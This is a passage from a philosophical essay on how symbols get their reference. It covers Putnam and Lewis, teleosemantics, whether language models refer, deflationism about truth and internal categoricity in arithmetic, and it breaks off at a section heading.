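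Putnam writes, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." Lewis thinks Putnam has missed that reference isn't wholly up to us. If our own decisions had to establish every constraint on reference, each constraint would be one more thing we say or think, and so more theory. Lewis denies that what we say and think settles even *how* our words get their referents.

Putnam thinks his opponents are relying on the world to fix a referent for each word, which it can't do. In his view, the mistake was to suppose that we could know everything about how to use a language and still need to find an interpretation for it. If understanding a sentence consists in knowing how to verify it, then we already understand "'cat' refers to cats", and we can reject the shuffled interpretation, on which "cat" refers to dogs, because we don't use the word that way.

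Lewis is right that the shuffle shows only that a collection of sentences can't fix its own reference. Something else might still fix it. But "causation" is an incomplete answer, because every entry has many causes. The agent's h entries depend on the hall, the air around the thermometer, the current in a wire and the boiler. Putnam remarks that the main cause of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks.

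Lewis thinks that causal theories often work but sometimes fail, and he prefers a different constraint, proposed by G. H. Merrill. Some classes of things are more natural than others. Pieces of gold resemble one another in a way that a random assortment of objects doesn't, and Lewis thinks this is a fact about the world, not about our words. Natural things and classes make better referents, and the right interpretation best balances making our theory true with giving its words natural referents. This constraint favors the interpretation "is warm" over "comes just after a warm room in the circle".

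Naturalness alone doesn't distinguish the hall from the kitchen, because both rooms are equally natural objects. But Lewis also allows causal descriptions. If "causes" has to refer to real causation and not to its shuffled counterpart, "the room that causes h entries" picks out the hall. And if "leaking" has to refer to a natural property, the agent can be wrong about the valves.

This requires accepting that natural classes exist independently of us, a position that van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls "anti-nominalism". Lewis reports that Putnam found it "medieval-sounding", and replies that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental.

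### Müller's dilemma

In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller argues that only an intention can single out the right cause. The word "gold" has causal connections with gold, but also with jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold. In his view, the word refers to the metal because speakers want to refer to the metal with it.

He uses this in a dilemma for the theory that the mind is a digital computer, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Suppose first that the symbols already mean something to the system. Then their meaning can't have come from the system's computation, because that computation used meaningful symbols from the start.

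Suppose instead that the symbols mean nothing to the system. Then it has no beliefs, desires or attention, since all of these are about something. But acquiring meaning requires a desire to refer, so the system can never begin to acquire it. Müller concludes that a purely computational system has meaningful symbols only if they are built in.

Some philosophers deny that a computer could run on meaningless symbols. John Haugeland held that we can make sense of a processor executing a program only if it responds to the instructions as meaningful. Müller disagrees, and thinks a computer acts in accordance with its program in the same way that a vending machine takes coins and releases a can, without understanding any rule.

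He also thinks John Searle's Chinese room overstates what a computer has to work with. Searle imagines himself in a room, using an English manual to produce correct Chinese replies without understanding them. But Searle understands the manual, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it, while a computer that runs on meaningless symbols has none of these advantages.

The weak point is the claim that meaning always requires an earlier intention. Müller's evidence comes from public languages, whose speakers can already think about gold before they name it, so it doesn't show how a system's first symbols get their meaning. A desire to refer to gold is already about gold, and that needs an explanation too. If the explanation involves an earlier desire, the regress continues. Otherwise, something other than a desire can make a mental state about gold, and perhaps it could do the same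 for a symbol. Müller suggests that desire is the non-computational ingredient in humans and other animals, but this doesn't explain how a desire comes to be about its object.

The other half of the dilemma is more convincing, but it doesn't show that a system needs an interpreter. If a symbol's meaning doesn't come from computation, it could come from wiring or evolution, and the system could then compute with it.

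### Liu's claimed proof

Liu's (2025) preprint, *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to show by a Gödel-style argument that no purely symbolic system can ground itself. "Grounding" here means tying symbols to the world, not groundedness in Kripke's sense. The argument starts from four definitions.

1. Each symbol has a set of symbols that define it directly, which may be empty. The *grounding set* contains any symbols whose meaning comes from outside.
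2. The *closure* of a symbol contains the symbol itself, the symbols that define it, the symbols that define those, and so on.
3. A symbol is *groundable* if its closure contains at least one member of the grounding set.
4. A system is *purely symbolic* if its grounding set is empty.

By this definition, nothing in a purely symbolic system is groundable, because the grounding set is empty and a closure has nothing from it to contain. This first step of Liu's proof requires no arithmetic or self-reference. The definition formalizes Harnad's dictionary example. Anyone who thinks symbols can get their meaning another way, such as from how a system uses them, can reject it.

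The proof then applies the diagonal lemma to the predicate "is not groundable" to get a sentence P that the system proves equivalent to the claim that P is not groundable. Liu argues that either case is a problem. If P is groundable, the system refutes a groundable sentence, and if it is not, the system proves a sentence that is meaningless by the system's own definitions.

Only the second possibility can arise in a purely symbolic system, and it isn't a contradiction. The system also proves 0 = 0, which is no more groundable than P, so the diagonal step adds nothing to the argument.

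It also fails to establish the theorem's claim that the system can't consistently and completely determine which of its sentences are groundable. The system can easily do this by defining "groundable" as "not identical to itself", which applies to nothing, and then correctly proving that each sentence isn't groundable. The liar paradox depends on T-sentences, and no similar principle connects being groundable with being true or provable.

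Liu's second theorem states that every consistent system with a finite, nonempty grounding set proves some sentence that isn't groundable. This time the proof depends on the diagonal step, but it wrongly assumes that a consistent system can't refute a groundable sentence. For example, "The cellar is at 90 degrees" could be groundable and still be false.

The theorem fails for a consistent system whose grounding set contains a single symbol, which defines every other symbol and formula. Everything in that system is groundable, so it can't prove an ungroundable sentence, and its version of P is a false sentence that it can refute. The example also shows that the definition of "groundable" is faulty, because it requires only one grounded word somewhere in a chain of definitions, even if all the others are meaningless.

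Liu also argues that no fixed algorithm could do all the grounding a system needs. This argument fails too, because it treats the system and the algorithm as one larger system and applies the second theorem to it.

### Do human interpreters escape the argument?

The symbols in many machines get their meaning from people. The "End" on Müller's washing machine means something to him but not to the machine. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) similarly argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that humans have already grounded. But not all meaning can come from someone else, so people must get theirs in some other way.

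Putnam's argument makes it hard to explain how an outside interpreter could fix what a symbol refers to. An interpreter who tells us that the symbol h refers to the hall is using the word "hall", or a thought about the hall, and we can shuffle the referents of words and thoughts as easily as those of h. Putnam applies the argument to psychological theories in which the brain computes in an inner language, "mentalese". If the brain's program for using mentalese is all there is to understanding it, and the program refers only to what is inside the head, then nothing connects mentalese with the outside world.

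Some philosophers credit the mind with a special power to refer to things. Putnam considers this unhelpful and probably bad science, but he accepts that such a power would solve the problem. Lewis doubts that it would, and asks why grasping a cat with a mysterious mental faculty should fix reference any better than holding her in your hands. If Putnam can reinterpret the word "causes", he can reinterpret "grasps" in the same way.

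Perception offers a less mysterious solution. Reynolds writes in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference* that Putnam later redirected his argument against indirect realism, the view that we perceive objects only through mental representations of them. Reynolds argues that people who hold a causal theory of reference should accept direct realism instead. Someone who sees the hall directly doesn't have to work out what a mental picture of it represents.

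Direct perception might explain how people can interpret symbols, but that explanation relies on their contact with the hall, and the heating agent also has contact with it through a thermometer. Anyone who thinks the agent still needs an interpreter has to explain why seeing the hall can make a person's thoughts refer to it when measuring its temperature can't make the agent's symbols refer to it.

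## The view that selection gives symbols their meaning

A thermometer connects the heating agent to the hall, but a causal connection alone doesn't explain how the agent could be wrong. Suppose the entry "the hall is warm" means whatever causes the agent to store it. Warm air usually causes it, but sunlight on the thermometer sometimes does. The entry would then mean "the hall is warm or the sun is on the thermometer", which is correct either way. The cause of every apparent mistake would become part of the entry's meaning, so the agent could never store a false entry.

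Teleosemantics avoids this by appealing to a symbol's purpose. On this view, a symbol means what some process of selection has shaped it to track. The entry is about the hall's warmth because its function is to track that warmth, and it fails to perform that function when sunlight triggers it.

### The frog and the fly

The job has to come from something other than a mind, or the theory would explain meaning by assuming it. Most versions therefore use a biological notion of function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an item's function is usually whatever earlier items of its kind did that led selection to preserve them. A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, which is why we can call the heart defective. Natural selection is the standard source of functions, but many philosophers also accept individual learning.

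In Ruth Millikan's influential version, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger nearby, and otherwise wasted energy. So the splash means that there is danger here and now. It can mean this even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as there was danger often enough to make diving worthwhile.

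The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as in a frog that catches flies.

1. The frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving comes into view.
2. The signal makes the frog's tongue dart out. The mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer.
3. Selection preserved this mechanism because it fed the frog, so feeding the frog is its function.
4. On the occasions when the mechanism fed earlier frogs, there was food where the signal indicated.
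5. The signal therefore means "there is frog food here now". If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal is false.

Nothing inside the frog reads the signal and works out what it stands for. The tongue mechanism only has to respond to it.

Signals can also have parts that vary separately. A honey bee's dance includes a run whose length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the other bees fly accordingly. Changing the direction of the run predictably changes the dance's meaning, much as replacing "hall" with "kitchen" changes the meaning of an entry.

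### A map that draws itself

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, reaches the same view from a puzzle about maps. People often compare beliefs to maps of the world. But a map has meaning because someone draws or reads it, and that person can give it meaning only through their own beliefs. If those beliefs are maps too, they need a reader inside the person's head, who also needs beliefs, and so on forever. Philosophers call this mistake a homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man".

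Demski doubts the obvious reply that the map corresponds to the territory whether or not anyone reads it, because he suspects that correspondence requires a viewpoint. If correspondence means that the map contains information about the territory, he objects that information is relative to somebody's probabilities. If it means that pieces of the map line up with pieces of reality, he objects that someone has to decide how to divide reality into pieces.

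Demski objects to the view that a symbol means whatever gives the map its best overall fit with the world, because many things fit each other by accident. The cracks in a ceiling might match the streets of a town perfectly without being about them. The view also has trouble with false beliefs. Someone blindfolded in Paris who thinks they are in London could have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is wrong throughout. The picture fits London better, but it is still a false picture of Paris. A defender could say that years of accurate beliefs keep the overall fit in place, but Demski doubts that there must always be enough of them. He also dislikes making each symbol's meaning depend on the whole map. If someone writes a love letter across a street map, the fit gets worse, but the street symbols mean what they did before.

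His solution is to include the map-maker in the account, as though the map drew itself. A process adjusts the map to match the territory, and each symbol means what the process has optimized it to reflect. The cracks in the ceiling are not about the town, because nothing adjusted them to match it. The blindfolded person's beliefs are about their surroundings, even if they are inaccurate, because the person formed them to match those surroundings.

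Selection also explains why a map is about a city and the city is not about the map, since selection changes the map to fit the city and not the other way round. Information can't explain the difference because it is symmetric. The map carries as much information about the city as the city does about the map.

The heating agent shows why the direction matters. Suppose it stores "the hall is at 20 degrees" when the hall is at 17. The entry is a description if the agent corrects it to match the hall, and a target if the agent heats the hall to match it. Demski's formula seems to imply that the hall's temperature represents the target, since the boiler adjusts the temperature to match the target. Millikan's notion of a consumer gives a reason to deny this, because nothing in the building uses the hall's temperature to find out what the target is.

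### What replaces the interpreter

In this account, selection determines what symbols mean, a role the previous view gave to an outside interpreter. Selection may have happened in the system's past, as with the frog, or may happen within the system, as when an agent keeps the settings that lead to better predictions. The process does not need to represent anything itself. Evolution, for example, produced signals about food without representing food.

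The heating agent is a less clear case. If an engineer designed it to track the hall's temperature, its symbols get their functions from the engineer's intentions, so their meaning still comes from a person. If the agent tried its own connections and kept those that stopped the pipes from freezing, the functions would come from that process instead. Even then, an engineer might have decided that frozen pipes count as failure.

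Demski identifies teleosemantics with "reference maintenance" and finds it highly compatible with the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's book *On the Origin of Objects*. On this view, a symbol refers to something because a system keeps the two matched, not because someone once attached a label. If the hall thermometer drifts, recalibrating it helps ensure that the entries still refer to the hall.

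Speakers together maintain the meanings of public words. Suppose you tell someone "your hair is a mess" because you have noticed that it is. They may conclude that you dislike them, or that you consider them a close friend, but you chose the words to match the state of their hair. Lies are harder to explain, because a liar chooses words to produce a false belief. Demski separates what a speaker is trying to achieve from what the words mean in the community. He compares a community's language to a shared map, which its members keep accurate by exposing lies and correcting misused words.

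### Which function?

Selection usually favors a trait for a chain of effects. The frog's visual system responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it, which helped it survive and reproduce. Each link in this chain helps explain why the system exists, so its function could be to detect small moving things or to detect food. The meaning of the signal depends on which function we choose.

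Karen Neander disagrees with Millikan about what the frog's signal means. She argues that selection can only have favored the visual system for responses it was capable of, and the system can't respond to whether something is nutritious. In her view, the signal means "something small, dark and moving is here". A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore hasn't misperceived it, although the frog would misrepresent the world if brain damage made it treat a large, looming shape as prey.

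Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show how strange Millikan's answer can be. A mutation gives these colour-blind animals a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

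Both theories give definite answers, so the problem is mostly that philosophers disagree about which part of the history of selection matters. Some think a frog's signal need not have a more precise meaning. Karl Bergman, for example, compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs.

This indeterminacy is much milder than the one in Putnam's argument, which lets "hall" refer to the kitchen. If the hall entries control the hall's radiator, the kitchen doesn't help explain why that arrangement worked. Putnam could reinterpret this explanation too, but a defender of teleosemantics can reply, as Lewis did, that the actual history matters, not a sentence about it.

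### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp colliding by accident and forming an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would not notice the difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so nothing in his brain has a function in the usual teleosemantic sense. The theory therefore implies that he has no beliefs, which many people find absurd.

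Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. Water is H₂O, so there can't be water without H₂O, even though it was natural in 1700 to think there could be. They argue that meaning also has a hidden nature, which lies in a thing's history. Other categories in biology depend on history too. For example, a perfect copy of your child, assembled by chance, would not be your offspring.

David Papineau regards teleosemantics as a claim about what meaning is in the actual world, so for him an imaginary Swampman doesn't matter. Peter Schulte objects that a theory that reduces meaning to selection can't allow even a possible exception. Bence Nanay instead removes history from the theory. For him, roughly, a trait has a function if performing it would help the organism survive and reproduce. Swampman's brain states could then have functions from the start, but critics have attacked this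 account of functions heavily.

The example is less damaging for theories that include learning, since Swampman would presumably start to acquire functions as soon as he learned something. But it still raises a problem for any system that describes its own semantics. Swampman and Davidson have the same memories (or apparent memories) and would give the same account of what their words mean. If the standard theory is right, Davidson's account is correct and Swampman's is meaningless, yet neither could tell which account was his by examining his own present state.

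### Does selection depend on a viewpoint?

Demski objects to other theories because they use information, which he says requires a viewpoint. This objection might also apply to his own theory. He explains the fit between map and territory as shared information that one can decode "via some specific intended correspondence", and he writes that a thing's purpose isn't a "physical" fact.

Evolutionary history can answer part of this objection. How much information a signal carries about food depends on the probabilities you start with. But for a population of frogs, there are also facts about how often such signals coincided with food and what happened to the frogs. Those facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, and selection would have taken place even if nobody had ever described it. The word "intended" is a problem only if it requires a mind that already has meaningful thoughts. For the frog,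 the intended correspondence is the one that explains how its ancestors fed themselves.

Somebody applying the theory still has to decide which past signals count as the same kind, and how far back to look. The ancestors of penguins had forelimbs selected for flying, but most theorists wouldn't say that a flipper is for flight, and some restrict functions to recent selection for this reason. Different decisions can give the same signal different meanings. So although selection can produce useful signals without an observer, it is less clear that selection alone gives each signal exactly one meaning.

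### Reference in language models

Language models, which learn to predict text, are a hard case because they are trained largely on human writing. Bender and Koller compared them to an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts sending replies. Its replies seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The revised version (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

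Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The link is indirect, but most people can refer to enriched uranium without ever having encountered it. For the history of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a stage of training in which human raters rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and a program adjusts the model to produce answers they would rank highly. States that help the model give true answers persist because they carry the right information. More tentatively, they argue that text prediction may be enough in narrow domains. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the board.

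They also argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a model that learns from perfect recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would have very rich data but would still be predicting the next piece of a recording.

Against this view, Florin Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed themselves and flee. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, but training selects a language model for producing adequate language, so its connection with the world belongs to the human raters. In his view, a child learning the word "cat" has already encountered cats, and the word attaches to those encounters.

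The uranium example shows that depending on other people doesn't rule out reference. But raters reward answers they *believe* are true, so if they share a mistake, training rewards the mistake. This makes it unclear whether the function of the model's states is to track uranium or to track what raters believe about uranium, which is the frog problem again. The raters are instructed to reward true answers, which supports the first reading, but then the function depends partly on human intentions.

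Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks the debate starts from the wrong idea of reference. Rhee accepts that language models refer to things indirectly, but argues that reference is not just a single link between a word and a thing. It also involves, on this view, abilities such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee also discusses Mandelkern and Linzen, who hold that the words in a model's training text already refer to things because of how a community has used them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues instead that only a speaker's intentions can select among the many possible interpretations of an expression, and that language models have no such intentions. Like Müller's argument, this one does not explain how an intention comes to be about anything.

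A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper asked how such a model differs from an ordinary feedback controller, which people also adjust until it works. On a teleosemantic view, the two might differ only in complexity, and the controller's reading might mean something too. This is less surprising given that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands them or knows what they mean.

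### Having a meaning and knowing it

A frog's signal can mean that there is food nearby even though the frog doesn't know what a signal is. Similarly, you can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and you can think that a friend knows today is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of anything in her brain. If teleosemantics is true, people were referring to things for thousands of years before anyone proposed the theory.

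Suppose the heating agent tries to represent its own semantics and stores "the function of 'hall' entries is to track the hall". This entry contains new symbols, such as "function" and "track", and the agent could go on to describe their functions too, perhaps without end. This series is harmless because the history of "hall" already makes it refer to the hall, whether or not the agent explains "function".

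Entries about functions need functions of their own. If the agent stored them and never used them, they might have no definite meaning on Millikan's theory, because no consumer would depend on their being right. They would have a use if the agent consulted them after a fault to decide which thermometer to check. The agent could then also be wrong about itself, for example if someone rewired the building years ago and the entries labelled "hall" have tracked the kitchen and controlled its radiator ever since. The agent would have to learn this from maintenance records or by heating one room at a time, because the label would be the same either way.

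## The view that no account of meaning from outside is needed

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for something that ties words to things, as defenders of teleosemantics and of the view that symbols need an interpreter both do. Anyone who can already use the words "hall" and "warm" can use them to state when "the hall is warm" is true, and on this view nothing further needs explaining.

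### What the word "true" is for

When applied to truth, this view is called deflationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that T-sentences, or something very like them, capture everything significant about truth. On this view, true sentences need not share a hidden nature. No single explanation covers both "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela", which is true because of Venezuela's political history, and "the earth revolves around the sun", which is true because of the physics of the solar system.

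We need the word "true" to assert sentences we can't list, such as an ancient mathematician's lost theorems. English has no pronoun that can stand in for a whole sentence, so someone who trusts Smith completely can't say "whatever Smith says, it" and has to add "is true". Quine called the word a device of disquotation, since calling the sentence "snow is white" true is just calling snow white.

Truth also seems to explain why people succeed. If Mary believes that a party is at 1001 Northside Avenue and her belief is true, she will probably get there. Deflationists reply that we could drop the word "true" and say that she believes the party is at that address and it is. If we don't know which address she has in mind, "her belief is true" covers all the possible addresses. Philip Kitcher objects that this doesn't explain systematic success, as when someone keeps finding their way with the same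 map. A deflationist can answer that the map puts the station by the river and the station is by the river, and so on for the other places. But it's fair to ask why one map is right about so many places.

Deflationists can't accept every T-sentence, because Tarski's theorem applies to their language too. Paul Horwich leaves out the T-sentences that lead to paradox, while others change the logic. Anyone who wants a language to contain its own truth predicate faces the same choices, and deflationism doesn't make them easier.

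T-sentences also can't explain meaning on their own. If "white" had meant green, "snow is white" would have been false even though snow is white. Field therefore applies "true" only to sentences that the speaker already understands. But then, Horwich says, using T-sentences to explain both "true" and the meaning of other words would be like solving one equation with two unknowns. Horwich explains meaning by how people use words, and Robert Brandom by the inferences people draw with them. Field adds correlations between a speaker's mental states and the world, which brings back something like the heating agent's thermometer. So deflationism may remove the need for a richer language that *explains* truth, but whether symbols need an interpreter depends on whether one of these accounts of meaning works.

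### Questions that end at home

Quine approached reference through translation. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", since you never see one without the other. To choose between them, the linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first decide which of the speaker's words means "same". A different decision there can make "attached part of a rabbit" fit the speaker's answers too.

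Quine thought that English was no different. He described a shuffle like Putnam's, in which each name refers to the whole universe apart from its usual referent, and each predicate changes to match. He held that a question about what a word refers to makes sense only relative to a language in which to answer it, much as a question about position needs a frame of reference. You can then ask what the words in the answer refer to, but in practice these questions end when you reach your own language, take its words at face value, and accept that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

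This stops the regress, but any agent can store "'hall' refers to the hall", including the one in the rewired building whose "hall" entries have tracked the kitchen for years. Quine could reply that the sentence is fine in the agent's own language, and that an engineer who wonders which room "hall" means is asking how to translate the word into English. But the engineer still needs to know which translation is right. Quine held that if two translations fit everything a speaker does and is disposed to do, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. This is incompatible with teleosemantics, on which meaning depends on history, because two speakers with the same dispositions could have different histories.

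In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the regress of interpretations should never have started. He imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and writes the correct series up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. The pupil insists he is going on in the same way. His teacher could explain the rule further, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation too.

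In section 201, Wittgenstein considers what would follow if a rule could guide us only through an interpretation. Any action could then fit the rule under one interpretation and break it under another, so we could not speak of following or breaking rules at all. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. The heating agent might store the rule "below 18 degrees, switch the boiler on", but it doesn't need another stored rule for applying that one, because eventually a circuit closes without one.

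Something outside the agent may still matter. A faulty circuit that closes only at 12 degrees also acts without interpreting anything, so acting without interpretation does not explain what makes one response correct and another a mistake. Kripke read Wittgenstein as holding that no fact about a speaker considered alone can settle this, and that we judge whether people are following a rule by their agreement with their community. On that reading, other people serve as a kind of outside checker. Many philosophers reject it, partly because Wittgenstein himself calls the paradox a misunderstanding.

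### Two sets of numbers with one structure

Taking your own words at face value has a technical version in arithmetic. The usual axioms of arithmetic have interpretations with extra infinite numbers. In 1888, Richard Dedekind proved that you can exclude these if the axiom of induction covers every set of numbers. All interpretations are then isomorphic, meaning you can pair off their objects so that zero goes with zero and successors go with successors. Logicians call such a theory categorical. But the proof assumes that "every set" really means every set, and someone persuaded by Putnam's argument will ask what fixes that meaning. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) similarly objects that Dedekind's argument supports the uniqueness of the numbers by appealing to the uniqueness of something much more complex.

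Internal categoricity avoids talk of interpretations. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined two people, Kurt and Michael, who each have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". Once each adds the other's words to his own language, they can prove that their numbers have the same structure. Like a theorem about primes, this theorem is about numbers. Button and Walsh (2015) emphasise in *Structure and Categoricity* that it doesn't mention sentences, truth or reference.

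Väänänen (2020), in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*, proves a version of internal categoricity for first-order arithmetic. Kurt and Michael count the same objects, but possibly in different orders. Michael might start with Kurt's 1, then take Kurt's 0, then continue with 2, 3 and so on. Both accept induction: if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it.

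One of Kurt's numbers and one of Michael's are partners if a finite list of pairs starts with their two zeros, goes from each pair to the pair of their successors, and ends with those two numbers. Arithmetic can code such a list as a single number.

1. Kurt's zero has a partner, because the list can stop after its first pair.
2. If Kurt's number a has a partner b, adding another pair to the list makes their successors partners. By induction on Kurt's numbers, each of them has a partner.
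3. Kurt's zero has only one partner. If a has only one partner, so does its successor. By induction, each of Kurt's numbers has exactly one.
4. The same reasoning, using induction on Michael's numbers, shows that each of his numbers is the partner of exactly one of Kurt's.
5. Adding zero changes nothing, and adding the successor of b gives the successor of what you get by adding b. So, by induction, the partner of a sum is the sum of the partners. A similar argument works for products.

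Any sentence of arithmetic therefore holds of Kurt's numbers if and only if it holds of Michael's, so if they disagree about a sentence, only one of them can be right.

The proof applies induction to properties such as "has a partner among Michael's numbers", which Kurt can't express without Michael's vocabulary. The proof needs induction to hold for these properties too. Suppose Michael had extra infinite numbers and Kurt didn't. Michael's zero would have a partner among Kurt's numbers, and so would the successor of any number with a partner, but his infinite numbers would have none. Induction would therefore fail for "has a partner among Kurt's numbers", even if it held for every property Michael could express in his original vocabulary. Field has questioned whether Kurt is entitled to assume that Michael will extend induction to Kurt's words.

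A sceptic can also accept the theorem but reinterpret it, since every step of the proof still works if *both* men have extra infinite numbers arranged in the same way. Väänänen accepts that the first-order theorem covers only structures that the shared language can describe, not every structure that someone could construct from outside. He still considers internal categoricity more basic than the ordinary kind, because its finite proof doesn't rely on set theory and so doesn't start a regress of background theories. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) agrees that the proof doesn't rely on set theory, and adds that the internal result implies Dedekind's when "every set" has its full meaning.

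*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) replies that the proof works only in a language that already combines the two vocabularies. If Kurt and Michael count different objects, the proof also needs a background theory of arithmetic that covers both. Someone who believes that several kinds of arithmetic are equally good could refuse to grant either the combined language or the background theory.

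Button and Walsh argue that the theorem can't defeat the sceptic, since it isn't about how words relate to objects. On their reading, Parsons answers the sceptic simply by using his own language, in which "27" refers to 27, and the theorem answers a different worry, that Kurt might be the only person who speaks that language. Maddy and Väänänen similarly conclude in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) that such arguments have worked better for questions within mathematics than for recent metaphysical ones.

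Button and Walsh cite Timothy Bays's objection to the sceptic, that describing the unwanted interpretations requires the idea of a formula, which can have any *finite* length. If the sceptic is right that our words don't determine which numbers are finite, the argument relies on a notion the sceptic isn't entitled to. This is a good reason to keep taking "finite" at face value, although it doesn't explain how the word got a definite meaning.

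### Does truth add anything to arithmetic?

Deflationists value "true" for its use in generalisations, but T-sentences are often too weak to prove these generalisations. From T-sentences you can prove that "if it is raining, then it is raining" is true, and do the same for any other sentence of the form "if p, then p". But you can't prove that *all* such sentences are true, because a proof can use only finitely many T-sentences, which leave the other cases open.

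A natural remedy is to add compositional axioms, which resemble Tarski's clauses. For example, "every number has F" is true if and only if F(n) is true for every number n. Here "true" applies only to sentences of arithmetic.

In the late 1990s, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland argued that such axioms create a problem for deflationism. If truth has no substance, then adding a theory of truth to Peano arithmetic shouldn't let you prove any new sentences in the language of arithmetic. Logicians call a theory of truth that meets this condition *conservative* over arithmetic. Shapiro and Ketland argued that an adequate theory of truth is not conservative, because it lets you prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove alone, by Gödel's second theorem.

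Whether the compositional axioms have this effect depends on induction. Enayat and Pakhomov (2018) report in *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* that Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan showed in 1981 that the axioms are conservative if induction doesn't cover sentences containing "true". In *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination*, Leigh (2013) proved this by analysing the structure of proofs instead, and extended the result to many other theories.

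If induction does cover "true", the consistency proof is short.

1. The basic axioms about addition and multiplication are true, by the compositional axioms.
2. Each of Peano arithmetic's induction axioms is true. To show this for a property F, apply induction to "the sentence F(n) is true".
3. The rules of proof preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so it is not a theorem.

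Steps 2 and 3 both use induction for sentences containing "true", but step 2 alone yields no new arithmetical theorems. *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) states that the theory remains conservative if you add the axiom that every induction axiom of Peano arithmetic is true. New theorems come from reasoning about proofs of every length, and very little induction is enough to produce them. Wcisło and Łełyk (2017), in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate*, show that new theorems appear even if you extend induction only to formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded.

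| Added to Peano arithmetic | New theorems about numbers? |
|---|---|
| Compositional axioms, without induction for "true" | No |
| The same, plus "every induction axiom of Peano arithmetic is true" | No |
| Compositional axioms, plus induction for "true" with bounded quantifiers | Yes |
| Compositional axioms, plus "a disjunction of any finite length is true if and only if one of its parts is" | Yes |
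| Compositional axioms, plus full induction for "true" | Yes, including arithmetic's consistency |

The compositional axioms already prove the axiom about disjunctions for any particular number of parts. But Enayat and Pakhomov prove that stating it for all lengths at once is exactly as strong as adding induction for formulas that contain "true" and whose quantifiers are all bounded.

Avoiding compositional axioms doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) discusses a theory whose T-sentences cover only "positive" sentences, which excludes the liar sentence because that sentence negates "true". This theory is also conservative at first, but proves new theorems once induction covers "true".

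Field replies that deflationists never promised conservativeness in this sense. They need only hold that "true" helps in explanations by letting us generalise. He also attributes the new theorems to our understanding of numbers, since we expect induction to hold for any property we can express, including properties that involve truth. This defence is reasonable and fits well with internal categoricity, which also requires induction to cover new vocabulary. A deflationist who relies on internal categoricity would therefore struggle to justify excluding "true" from induction.

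Daniel Waxman argues that deflationary truth can be conservative. If we think of arithmetic as describing one intended structure, that structure already settles every arithmetical sentence, and adding a truth predicate doesn't change which ones are true. If we think of arithmetic as just a set of axioms, we can use a conservative theory of truth. Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi reject the second half of this argument. Jody Azzouni accepts that some deflationists will have to do without certain generalisations about truth, and thinks anyone who adds the means to prove them should stop calling the result deflationary.

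Lavinia Picollo and Thomas Schindler question the demand that adding "true" to arithmetic should yield no new arithmetical theorems. In their view, "true" serves the same function as quantifiers that range over sentences and predicates, and we have no reason to expect such quantifiers to meet that demand. This seems the best reply, because it explains the new theorems by the function that deflationists always gave the word. But it also means that a device for generalising can have real mathematical strength, so calling truth "thin" can't mean that it adds nothing to arithmetic.

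### Prediction in place of correspondence

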